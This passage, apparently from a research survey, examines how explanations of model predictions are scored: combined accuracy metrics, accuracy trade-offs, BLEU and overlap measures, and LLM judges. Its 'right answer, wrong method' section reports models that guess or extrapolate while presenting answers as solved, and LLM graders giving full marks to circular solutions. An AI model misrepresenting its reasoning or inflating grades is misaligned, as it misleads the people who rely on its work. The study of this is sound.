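*e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images and explain their answers, uses the second repair. It multiplies the share of correct answers by the average explanation score on those answers. This changes some rankings. On a version of e-SNLI with photographs as premises, the systems PJ-X and FME scored 59.6 and 58.5 out of 100 for their explanations. But FME answered 73.7% correctly and PJ-X 69.2%, so FME had the higher combined score, 43.1 to 41.2. On another dataset, a system called RVT had a higher explanation score than PJ-X, 67.1 to 65.4, but a lower combined score, 46.0 to 49.9.

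The benchmark's creators rejected the first repair because the shared items would be limited to those the weakest model can answer, and because a future model might fail on some of them. Their own solution also has a drawback, which is that models with quite different faults can get the same combined score. A model with 90% accuracy and an explanation score of 40 gets 36, as does a model with 60% accuracy and an explanation score of 60.

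This problem apparently doesn't explain the e-SNLI result. Multiplying the two columns of the e-SNLI table gives about 29% for predict-then-explain, 41% for explain-then-predict and 53% for the version with attention, so the order stays the same.

### Right answers and wrong reasoning since 2025

With current language models, researchers can check whether the written reasoning supports the answer. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) did this with competition mathematics. Expert judges, mostly former contestants at or near International Mathematical Olympiad level, checked whether solutions with correct final answers also had valid proofs. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores for final answers. When the proof also had to be valid, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, which left 59.5% of o3's answers with a correct proof.

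These judgments look reliable. Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the corpus and agreed in 90.4% of cases. If each judge errs with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p² and p is about 5%. The models are from 2025 and no longer the best, but the result shows that two models with similar answer accuracy can differ widely in reasoning quality.

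In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested eleven newer models on difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, including the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. They looked for correct answers where the model had guessed, searched or extrapolated from a few cases at the step the problem was meant to test. One model, for instance, wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" and then checked a candidate answer. PhD-level experts labelled 300 solutions without knowing how an automatic check had rated them. The researchers used these labels to tune and test a panel of three language models, which then judged all 3,528 solutions.

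The panel flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at 48.1%, ahead of Kimi-K3 at 46.9%, but Kimi-K3 leads by 41.7% to 38.0% when only unflagged correct answers count.

Ren and colleagues present their percentages as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the solutions that experts had flagged, but wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean ones. That claim is doubtful for models that rarely take shortcuts. If 10 of 100 solutions were bad, a panel with those error rates would catch about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 15 others. Missed cases outnumber false alarms only if more than about 30% of solutions are bad. The actual false-alarm rate may be lower than 17%, since the expert sample deliberately included many suspicious solutions, and the panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems.

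Another problem with the lowest figure, 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, is that it came from a stricter flagging rule. Gemini was on the panel and could not judge its own solutions, so a solution was flagged only if both other judges agreed. Solutions from GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 were flagged if two of the three judges agreed.

The percentages of flagged solutions also include some valid arguments that use an unintended method. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root, tests the odd numbers nearby, and multiplies runs of primes until one matches. The researchers flag this because it avoids the number theory that the problem was supposed to test. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves that the answer is right.

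A follow-up experiment suggests that the models often had no better method. The researchers told three of the stronger models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

Counting every mistake in a long chain of thought would also exaggerate the problem. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps lead to which conclusions and found that 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had backtracked. Of the rest, 14.4% led to a wrong answer and 6.0% to a correct one, as shares of all erroneous steps. Abandoned mistakes don't weaken the argument, so a fair grader has to work out which steps the answer depends on.

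Language models are not yet dependable graders for this purpose. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took mathematics problems with correct solutions and spoiled the reasoning while keeping the right answer. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, removed a needed fact from the problem, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Each of the nine models they tested could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. However, GPT-5 identified spoiled solutions as flawed only 51.6% of the time, and the best grader among the models, Claude Fable 5, did so 83.4% of the time. Human graders reached 74.5%, though on a set drawn only from the easier problems.

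In one problem, a collector has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The spoiled solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that there are 20 trucks, without any calculation. GPT-6 Astra supplied the missing equation, credited the solution with it, and gave full marks. Sun and colleagues found evidence that a correct final answer makes models more likely to approve a solution. When they altered the internal signals that the final answer produced in smaller models, the verdicts often flipped. A similar bias may be one reason the panel in the shortcut study missed so many of the solutions experts had flagged.

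## Does a better explanation cost prediction accuracy?

Explanation quality and prediction accuracy trade off only if raising a model's explanation score lowers its prediction accuracy. A model that predicts well but explains badly isn't evidence of a trade-off, because it may simply not have been trained to explain well.

Researchers have found that better explanations come with lower prediction accuracy in some systems and higher accuracy in others. Much of the loss seems to come from how they trained the models, although some loss may be unavoidable in one kind of system.

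### The price of a short rationale

Lei and colleagues train their system to minimize prediction error plus a penalty of λ₁ for each selected word and λ₂ for each switch between selected and unselected text. The system may therefore give up some accuracy to select fewer words or less fragmented text. Without the penalty, the generator could select the whole review, and the system would be an ordinary classifier.

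For the beer reviews, they tried λ₁ values from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁. With λ₁ at 0.0003, a ten-word phrase in the middle of a review adds 10 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0042 to the objective. Ten isolated words, with their 20 switches, add 0.0150, and a whole review of 145 words adds 0.0435. These amounts are large compared with the best full-text encoder's mean squared error of 0.0087. Adding a word to a phrase lowers the objective only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.0003, so training discourages the generator from selecting words that would improve the prediction only slightly.

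In practice, the error stayed close to the full-text level even when the system selected few words. Bastings, Aziz and Titov also plotted error against the share of text selected in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*. The error was lowest with the full text, but their system had a lower error than Lei's when both selected little text. The gap narrowed as the systems selected more.

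The two systems differ mainly in how the generator learns. Lei's generator makes random yes-or-no choices and learns from the results, which is noisy. In the newer system, the setting for each word can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between, so training can adjust it gradually.

This difference mattered a lot in a second experiment, which sorted sentences from film reviews into five levels of sentiment. A classifier given the full text was 47.4% accurate. With about 40% of the words, the newer system reached 45.8% and the older one 42.2%. The older method lost 5.2 points, and better training recovered 3.6 of them without selecting more text. The remaining 1.6 points may be a real effect of leaving words out, though the full-text figure has a margin of 0.8 points.

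The newer system's rationales were also more precise. For rationales about a beer's palate, precision rose from 80.2% to 89.8%, with both systems selecting 7% of the text. Here one change in training improved both the predictions and the rationales.

Selecting less text can even improve predictions. On the help forum, Lei's best fragments outperformed the full question bodies, presumably because the bodies contain a lot of irrelevant detail.

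These curves show how much prediction accuracy falls as rationales get shorter. That isn't quite the same as how much it falls as they get better, since a ten-word rationale may be no more convincing than a twenty-word one.

### When the training objective includes explanations

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, give two reasons why systems that predict only from selected words tend to lose accuracy. The predictor can't see the rest of the text, and the two networks are hard to train together. Their own predictor reads everything, while an extractor scores the importance of each word. Training minimizes

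L_task + α_f L_faith + α_p L_plaus

where L_task is the prediction loss, L_faith is based on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and L_plaus measures how far the importance scores are from human markings. The weights α_f and α_p determine how much the last two terms count.

The formula helps show where better explanations can conflict with prediction accuracy. If researchers extract rationales after training the predictor, its answers can't change, so its accuracy stays the same. In UNIREX, the faithfulness term changes the predictor by training it to depend on the selected words. The plausibility term trains only the extractor, as long as the extractor and predictor are separate networks. If they share a text encoder, all three terms affect the same weights.

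On five datasets, the best version of UNIREX beat the strongest earlier methods by an average of 32.9% on a composite of task performance, faithfulness and plausibility. This suggests one system can do fairly well on all three. But the composite can rise even when task performance falls, so the 32.9% gain doesn't show that the rationales improved without hurting task performance.

Models that write free-text rationales involve a similar balance. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained single networks to answer and explain, using the loss

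α L_task + (1 − α) L_LM

where L_LM measures how well the network predicts the words of human explanations. They tried values of α from 0.3 to 0.8 and kept the one with the best task accuracy, which was 0.5. They also trained each model five times and kept the run that performed best on the development set. Explanation quality apparently played no part in either choice. Camburu and colleagues had likewise chosen their settings for label accuracy alone.

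Choosing models this way can hide a trade-off. Suppose α = 0.5 gives 88% accuracy with mediocre explanations, and α = 0.3 gives 86% with good ones. Researchers who select on accuracy would report the first model and find no loss of accuracy, even though the model with better explanations is two percentage points less accurate.

Hase and colleagues compared four designs against networks trained only on labels. In the joint designs, one network learns from both labels and explanations. In the serial designs, one network writes explanations and a second reads them with the original input. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. T5, GPT-2 and BERT are language models from 2018 and 2019.

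| Design | T5, SNLI | T5, CommonsenseQA | GPT-2 and BERT, SNLI | GPT-2 and BERT, CommonsenseQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint, explanation based on the input | +0.30 | +0.42 | +0.24 | +2.85 |
| Joint, explanation based on input and answer | −0.16 | +0.11 | +0.22 | +1.90 |
| Serial, one explanation per question | −0.47 | −2.10 | −1.34 | −4.73 |
| Serial, one explanation per possible answer | −0.45 | 0.00 | −1.39 | −3.05 |

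Hase and colleagues concluded that there was no trade-off, and none of the T5 changes is statistically significant. Their conclusion is much better supported on SNLI, which has nearly 10,000 test items, so a true loss of more than about 1.4 points is unlikely. CommonsenseQA has only 950 development questions, so chance alone could produce a four-point gap, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss.

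They also reported no differences for the older networks, but this looks wrong for the serial designs. By the kind of test they describe, the two accuracy drops on SNLI have p-values of about 0.005, and the 4.7-point drop on CommonsenseQA has one of about 0.03. These drops weren't inevitable, because the second network still received the full input and could in principle have ignored the explanation. The explain-first networks in the e-SNLI study, which lost about two points, had to predict from the explanation alone.

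In another experiment, Hase and colleagues trained the joint T5 models to write explanations that would help a second network predict their answers. Accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, by up to 3.4 points, though no single drop was significant. The pattern could be due to how the models were selected, because each ordinary model was the best of five runs, while each new one came from a single run.

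### Training on rationales in 2025

Two studies from 2025 fine-tuned larger models on rationales that other language models had written. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) used Chinese tasks such as topic classification and reading comprehension. The table shows average scores on five tasks for Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

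| Training | Order at test time | 0.5B | 7B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | Answer only | 73.39 | 88.51 | 91.38 |
| Label, then rationale | Answer first | 68.09 | 84.42 | 89.88 |
| Rationale, then label | Rationale first | 61.25 | 80.02 | 87.03 |
| Separate losses | Answer first | 77.03 | 88.81 | 91.78 |
| Separate losses | Rationale first | 65.50 | 81.81 | 88.08 |

The usual ways of adding rationales lowered the scores, which Shi and colleagues attribute to how the loss is calculated. Training normally averages the loss over every token (a word or part of a word), and rationales are much longer than labels. If a rationale has 98 tokens and a label has two, the label makes up 2% of the average. They instead averaged the loss separately for the rationale and the label, then added the two averages. This was the only method that consistently beat training on labels alone,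 though the gain was just 0.3 to 0.4 points for the two larger models in the table.

They then varied the weights on the two losses, and equal weights gave the best scores. Predictions were therefore better with half the total weight on rationales than with none, whereas an inherent trade-off would have made them worse.

The models trained with separate losses still scored lower when they had to write a rationale before answering, by 11.5 points at the smallest size and 3.7 at the largest. Annotators examined cases where the 7B model failed only when it wrote the rationale first, and found that most of the errors were misreadings of the text, not faulty logic. Many of these tasks depend on one key phrase, and a model that discusses the whole text has more chances to misread something. Larger models also handled this order better without this fine-tuning. Writing the rationale first made almost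 no difference to their scores at 0.5 billion parameters and added 1.8 points at 32 billion.

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a more varied set of 18 datasets. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, with and without a rationale before each answer. The rationales lowered accuracy on 11 datasets but raised it by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets.

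Rationales improved accuracy more on harder tasks. Based on a line the researchers fitted to the results, rationales tend to help when label-only accuracy is below about 84%. (They report a positive slope, but the axis of their graph is reversed.) This is partly because a model that already gets 90% right has little room to improve.

Zhu and colleagues tested why rationales sometimes hurt accuracy by replacing them with meaningless sequences of the same length. Accuracy returned to the label-only level, so the harm came from the rationales' content. The result doesn't rule out that long rationales compete with the labels during training, because a meaningless sequence is trivial to learn and hardly competes with them.

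The researchers also read 100 cases in which only the model trained with rationales failed. The reasoning was wrong in 57, missed the point in 18, and merely repeated the problem in 23. For a news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a user conference, the model's rationale discussed the company's decisions and its answer was "business", but the correct category was science and technology. Training with rationales still reduced accuracy when they came from stronger generators than the original GPT-3.5.

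Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then grouped the predictions into ten confidence bands and calculated

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in band b and N is the total. If a model has 90% confidence in 100 answers and gets 60 right, the error is 0.30. Adding rationales reduced the error on 12 of the 18 datasets. On the five with the greatest improvement, the average fell from 0.506 to 0.059. Changes in calibration and accuracy had a correlation of 0.97, so there was little sign that one improved at the other's expense.

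### Do better explanations in a prompt help?

Explanations can also affect accuracy without any training. In Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning*, the researchers gave four models six worked examples before each question, and varied the explanations attached to the examples. The models ranged from Mistral-7B to Llama-3.3-70B, all well behind today's best. These are average accuracies in percent:

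| Task | No explanations | Model's own explanations | Explanations by o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 79.1 | 75.3 | 78.0 |
| Inference (e-SNLI) | 72.4 | 71.1 | 60.8 |
| Sarcasm (SNARKS) | 58.7 | 55.6 | 81.4 |
| Boolean logic | 67.1 | 87.7 | 91.6 |
| Causal judgment | 61.9 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 72.4 | 69.0 | 76.5 |

Adding explanations from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to the prompt raised accuracy by more than 20 points on sarcasm and logic but lowered it by almost 12 on e-SNLI. When people wrote the explanations instead, e-SNLI accuracy was 72.6%, slightly higher than with no explanations.

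Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether more faithful explanations lead to higher accuracy. They scored the models' own explanations with two automatic faithfulness tests and chose examples by score. Compared with choosing at random, choosing the most faithful explanations raised average accuracy by about one point under either test. Choosing the least faithful lowered it by 3.5 points under one test and 4.1 under the other.

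The apparent benefit of faithfulness in these averages depends heavily on the mathematics dataset. Across the other five tasks, faithfulness has no consistent effect on accuracy. Choosing the most faithful explanations lowers accuracy by 0.3 points under the first test and raises it by 1.1 under the second. Choosing the least faithful lowers it by 3.2 points under the first test and raises it by 2.8 under the second.

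### Training models to explain more faithfully

A more direct test is to train a model to give more faithful explanations and see how its answers change. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called FaithMATE in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to produce chains of thought that score well on a chosen faithfulness metric. Training each model with five metrics and two training methods produced 30 versions for each dataset.

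On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, all 30 versions were more accurate than the original models. The average gain was 7.8 points for models trained only on the most faithful chains and 6.3 for those trained to prefer the most faithful chain to the least faithful one. On LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning, accuracy rose in 17 of 30 cases and the average change was less than 0.1 points. Individual results ranged from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 5.6.

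These results are good evidence against a large general loss of accuracy, but they don't show that faithfulness improves accuracy. They compare the trained models with the same models before training, so the gains on OpenBookQA may come partly from practice with its questions and format. In one case, accuracy rose by 16.8 points even though the model's score on its target faithfulness metric fell. To separate the effect of faithfulness from that of practice, researchers would need to train the same models on randomly chosen chains of thought.

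### Is the cost inherent?

Some loss of accuracy is inherent when a model must predict from the rationale alone. An ideal predictor can ignore words it doesn't need, so removing words never improves its accuracy, and reduces it whenever those words carry information about the answer that the rationale lacks. Real predictors are not ideal, which is how they could do better with the forum fragments than with the full questions. The loss should be small when a single phrase settles the answer and larger when the evidence is spread across a long text. The benefit is that users know the predictor did not use the rest of the text.

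There is no general argument that a model that sees the full input must lose accuracy by also writing an explanation. Some of these models did lose accuracy, but the size of the drop varied with choices that researchers can change. Accuracy fell when long rationales dominated the training loss, when small models had to explain before answering, and when the task was easy enough to answer without written reasoning. Using separate losses for the rationale and the answer fixed the first problem, and larger models lost less accuracy when they explained first. On mathematics, writing out the reasoning first greatly improved accuracy.

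The best free-text explanations may still require lower prediction accuracy, because none of these studies reports both prediction accuracy and explanation quality across a range of loss weights. Hase and colleagues tried six weights and published results for the most accurate one, while Shi and colleagues reported how the weights affected task scores but not explanation quality. Grading the explanations from every model in such a search would show whether the most accurate model also explains best.

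## What does agreement with human explanations show?

Researchers most often score a rationale by comparing it with words that people marked or explanations that people wrote, or by asking raters for an opinion. High agreement with people is evidence that a rationale is plausible, as long as the markings, explanations or ratings are good. It can't establish that the rationale is faithful, because none of these methods measures how the model reached its prediction.

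### Overlap with marked words

Suppose a person marks a six-word phrase as the reason for a label, and a model selects a four-word phrase that shares three words with it. Precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/6. Token F1, calculated over individual words, is therefore 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / 1.25 = 0.60.

The ERASER benchmark also uses a stricter span score. It divides the number of words that both the model and the human selected by the number that at least one of them selected, which here is 3 / (6 + 4 − 3) = 3/7, or 0.43. DeYoung and colleagues calculate F1 from matching phrases and count a selected phrase as a match only if this ratio exceeds 0.5, so the model in the example gets no credit.

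When each side has a single phrase, the ratio equals F1 / (2 − F1), so a match requires a token F1 above about 0.67. DeYoung and colleagues meant the threshold as a lenient alternative to exact matching, since one extra word rarely changes a phrase's meaning. But it penalizes gaps heavily. If a person marks seven consecutive words and the model selects all but the middle one, token F1 is 0.92. The gap splits the selection into two three-word phrases, each with a ratio of 3/7, so the span score is zero.

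Some methods give every word an importance score instead of selecting words. DeYoung and colleagues evaluate these scores with the area under the precision-recall curve. They lower a cutoff so that more and more words count as selected, and record precision and recall at each step. The area is 1 if all the words people marked rank above all the others. Suppose a person marked two words of a five-word sentence, and the method ranks them first and third. Precision is 1/1 when the first marked word passes the cutoff and 2/3 when the second does. The area is roughly the mean of these two precisions, 0.83.

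This score means little without a baseline. On the commonsense questions of CoS-E, attention weights scored 0.606, but random importance scores got 0.594, probably because annotators marked a large share of each short question. On film reviews, attention weights scored only 0.417, but that is a better result because it is much further above the random score of 0.259.

### Do people mark the same words?

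Overlap scores assume that a second person would mark roughly the same words as the first. DeYoung and colleagues tested this on six of their seven datasets with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people each mark 10 words of a 100-word text, and 7 of those words are the same. They agree on 94 words, the 7 that both marked and the 87 that neither marked, so p_o is 0.94. Each person marks 10% of the words and leaves 90% unmarked, so p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67.

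The table shows human agreement alongside the best word overlap of any system that selects words or sentences. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and MultiRC tests reading comprehension.

| Dataset | Kappa between people | Token F1 between people | Best system's token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| CoS-E | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Film reviews | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
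| MultiRC | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| e-SNLI | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| FEVER | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The human scores are a rough ceiling for the systems' scores. A token F1 of 0.52 on CoS-E is fairly close to what a second person would get, but 0.46 on MultiRC is not.

Some of the human figures are probably too high, because for BoolQ, film reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own markings. The film reviews had two annotators, so a majority presumably means that both marked the word. If so, each annotator's recall is nearly perfect by construction, which is consistent with the reported figure of 0.989. The FEVER result comes from only 24 documents.

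Annotators can also agree and still produce a poor answer key. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that many annotators were asked to mark enough evidence to justify a label, but not all of it. If "great" appears three times in a review and the annotator marks it once, a model that selects all three has a precision of 1/3. In e-SNLI, annotators were allowed to mark words only in the hypothesis of a neutral pair, so a model loses precision if it also selects the relevant words of the premise. For some labels, such as "no personal attack", the evidence is the absence of certain words, which annotators can't highlight.

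### Comparing written explanations

For free-text rationales, the most common score is BLEU, which researchers originally developed for machine translation. In its usual form it is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference text. BP is a penalty for text that is shorter than the reference.

Suppose the human explanation is "The man is outside because he is in a park" and the model writes "The man is inside because he is in a park". The model's sentence matches 9 of 10 words, 7 of 9 two-word sequences, 5 of 8 three-word sequences and 3 of 7 four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is 0.66, or 66 on the usual 100-point scale, which is very high for an explanation that contradicts the human one.

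ROUGE counts matches in a similar way but puts more weight on recall, the share of the reference that appears in the generated text. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. The false sentence about the park would score 0.90.

Newer scores use language models to recognize paraphrases. BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, then matches it to the most similar word in the other text. BLEURT is a model trained to predict how people would rate a text against a reference. Both can give a reworded explanation a high score, but words such as "inside" and "outside" occur in similar contexts, so BERTScore may still give the false sentence a high score too.

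In their e-SNLI study, Camburu and colleagues found that BLEU scored a model's explanations almost as high as human ones, even though far fewer of the model's were correct. Three crowd workers had explained each test item, so the researchers scored the third explanation against the other two and got a BLEU score of 22.51. Their predict-then-explain network scored 22.40 against the same two references. Only about a third of its explanations for correctly labeled items were right, compared with about 90% of the crowd workers' explanations. The researchers concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and graded explanations by hand.

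BLEU ranked the three networks in the right order. Networks whose explanations were correct 35%, 50% and 64% of the time scored 22.40, 24.14 and 27.58. BLEU may therefore help compare similar systems trained on the same data, though three systems are limited evidence. It clearly fails as a measure of absolute quality, since two of the networks outscored the human explanations.

One likely reason is that e-SNLI explanations are formulaic. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite a finding that the explanations largely follow 28 templates, such as "X is another form of Y". A network that has learned the templates will match many word sequences in the human explanations even if it fills in the wrong X and Y.

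BLEU scores also depend on the software used to compute them. The WT5 system's published score on e-SNLI was 33.7. Schuff, Yang and colleagues recalculated it from the same explanations in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) and got 29.01. Many papers claim progress based on differences smaller than this gap of about 4.7 points.

### Do the scores match people's ratings?

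Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, compared automatic scores with human ratings. They asked 85 people to explain three diagrams of cause and effect, such as one of a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. Other people rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The researchers used top-rated explanations as references and calculated the Spearman correlation between the scores and the ratings, which is 1 if both rank the explanations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

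For informativeness, the correlation was 0.13 for BLEU with sequences of up to four words, 0.29 for ROUGE, 0.37 for BERTScore and 0.39 for BLEURT. The explanation "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake" had the top rating on both criteria but a BLEU score of zero. All the metrics were reasonably good at identifying bad explanations, but only BLEURT consistently scored good ones higher.

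Disagreement among the raters explains part of the weak correlation. Their agreement on informativeness, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), was only 0.38, even after the researchers removed the most disputed explanations. But with three raters per explanation, the usual correction for noisy ratings would raise BLEURT's correlation only from 0.39 to about 0.49. The test was also unusual because people wrote all the explanations, and they were explaining diagrams instead of a model's predictions.

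Studies of generated explanations found similar values. In *Chain of Explanation* (2022), which generated explanations of why a post is hateful, BLEURT had a correlation of 0.50 with informativeness and 0.41 with clarity, while BERTScore had 0.34 and 0.26. *e-ViL* compared metrics with ratings of 3,566 generated explanations of answers about images, and no metric had a correlation above 0.293. On one of its datasets, BLEU and ROUGE had no significant correlation with the ratings. METEOR, another word-matching score, was among the two best metrics in that study but the worst in Clinciu's, at 0.09, so a metric that does relatively well on one dataset can fail on another.

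Schuff and colleagues tested whether people notice a difference between systems whose scores differ. Crowd workers judged explanations from seven systems, along with e-SNLI's reference explanations, on 100 items. They answered whether the label was correct, whether the explanation was correct, whether it was grammatical, and whether it included the necessary common sense. The systems differed by up to 10.17 points in BLEU and 0.31 in BLEURT, but the highest- and lowest-scoring systems did not get significantly different ratings on any of the four questions.

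Schuff and colleagues call this disconnect alarming, but their results don't show that the scores are worthless. Only two comparisons between systems were significant, both on whether the explanation was correct, and in both the system people preferred also had a BLEU score about seven points higher. A study of this size can also miss real differences, especially if the raters are careless. The researchers discarded 31% of responses because workers had finished in under five minutes. The remaining workers rated the dataset's own labels as correct less often than any system's, although not by a significant margin.

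Researchers still use these scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares generated explanations with human ones using BERTScore and SacreBLEU, a standardized form of BLEU, to indicate how plausible users would find them. On one commonsense dataset, the best SacreBLEU score for one group of its systems is 10.6. That score can help rank those systems, but it doesn't show how many explanations are correct.

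### Reference explanations that make no sense

A similarity score is only as good as its reference text. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) found in *WT5?!* that many of the human explanations in CoS-E are low quality or nonsensical. For a question about what little Sarah thought boys had, where the answer is "cooties", the reference explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". For a question about what people fill with ink to print, it is "health complications". Wiegreffe and Marasović add that "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" is the explanation for 529 different items, probably all from one worker.

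Good explanations can score badly when they are compared with a dataset's reference explanations. Narang and colleagues wrote their own explanations for some CoS-E questions and got a BLEU score of 0.51, while their WT5 model, trained on the dataset's explanations, scored 5.17. They don't believe the model's explanations were better than theirs, and suspect it had picked up quirks of the reference explanations.

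Crowd workers also judged whether each explanation supported its label, and an explanation counted as good if most of its five raters said it did. The table shows the percentage of 100 items that passed.

| Dataset | Human references | WT5's rationales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoS-E | 16 | 30 |
| e-SNLI | 78 | 90 |
| Film reviews | 99 | 94 |
| MultiRC | 51 | 50 |

If raters reject 84% of the references, similarity to those references doesn't indicate quality. Even on e-SNLI, people preferred the model's explanations, so a future model could get a lower BLEU score by writing better explanations than the references.

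Using a single reference has another drawback, because most answers have several good explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend that dataset creators collect more than one per item and report how much annotators differ. Northeastern University's *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* describes a different check, measuring whether a human explanation helps a model do the task. This might catch the horror film example, but the accuracy losses from training on rationales suggest that even a correct explanation can fail to help.

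### Ratings by people

Raters can judge a rationale directly, without an answer key. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, advises that all work on free-text explanations include some human evaluation, even if only on a sample. What the ratings mean depends on the question raters are asked. "Does this explanation support the label?" is easy to answer, but a rationale can support the label with a false statement. Clinciu's raters judged informativeness and clarity separately, yet the two ratings had a correlation of 0.82, so many raters may have based both on the same general impression.

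The way researchers present a rationale also affects how raters judge it. When WT5 selected several phrases from a text, Narang and colleagues showed raters one phrase at a time. The raters could reject a bad phrase but couldn't tell if an important one was missing. The 94% for film reviews is therefore closer to precision than to F1.

Shi and colleagues used a more detailed scheme in their 2025 study of Chinese language tasks. Two annotators scored 100 rationales from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

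- conciseness, meaning no unnecessary length or repetition
- comprehensiveness, meaning that the rationale covers all the key points
- logical coherence, meaning no gaps or contradictions
- "faithfulness", meaning that the rationale reflects the input text and the final label

The last criterion differs from faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, which concerns the model's actual reasons. The experiment shows the difference, since the rationales got much better ratings when the researchers gave the model the correct label in advance. With the label supplied, the model had no prediction of its own to explain, so its rationales only justified the label it was given.

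### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models instead. The tests of written reasoning described earlier give some idea of how well these judges match people. If half the solutions were good and half bad, the error rates from Ren's study of mathematical and scientific shortcuts imply that a panel of three models would agree with the experts 72% of the time (a kappa of 0.44). Annotators in ERASER agreed more closely about which words to mark, though the tasks are hardly comparable. The choice of judge can also matter a lot, since Claude Fable 5 was far better than GPT-5 at spotting deliberately spoiled mathematics solutions.

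Language-model judges also have known biases. They tend to score faulty reasoning too highly when the final answer is correct, which is a serious problem when the goal is to score the reasoning separately from the answer. Other research has found that they tend to favor longer texts, their own writing, and whichever of two answers comes first. Researchers can reduce some of these biases by showing each pair in both orders and, as Ren and colleagues did, by not letting a model judge its own work.

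The preference for length is harder to remove, and it matters because long rationales often contain padding. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied step-by-step rationales for judging whether claims on social media are true. They removed one step at a time and measured how the probability of the verdict changed. Even in rationales with correct verdicts, an average of 42.85% of the steps made the verdict less likely, and most steps had almost no effect. Models with stronger reasoning tended to write more steps, so a judge that treats length as thoroughness would score their rationales higher for the extra steps.

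A judge's task is easier when researchers ask narrow questions instead of a general one about quality. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models that decide whether an image would persuade people of a message and give a reason for the decision. GPT-6 Astra judged whether the image supported the claims in the reason, and GPT-5 judged whether the final decision matched the reason's overall assessment. The researchers checked both procedures against human annotations. The tested models came from other families, so neither judge graded its own writing.

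These narrow questions don't cover whether the reason is a good one. For the message "Make coffee at home", one model called an image persuasive because it showed a well-equipped kitchen with a coffee machine. The machine was in the picture and the decision matched the reason, so the answer would probably pass both tests. But the people who rated the image mostly found it unpersuasive. Lee and colleagues found that models often did this, treating anything related to the message as evidence that an image is persuasive.

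### Why agreement can't show faithfulness

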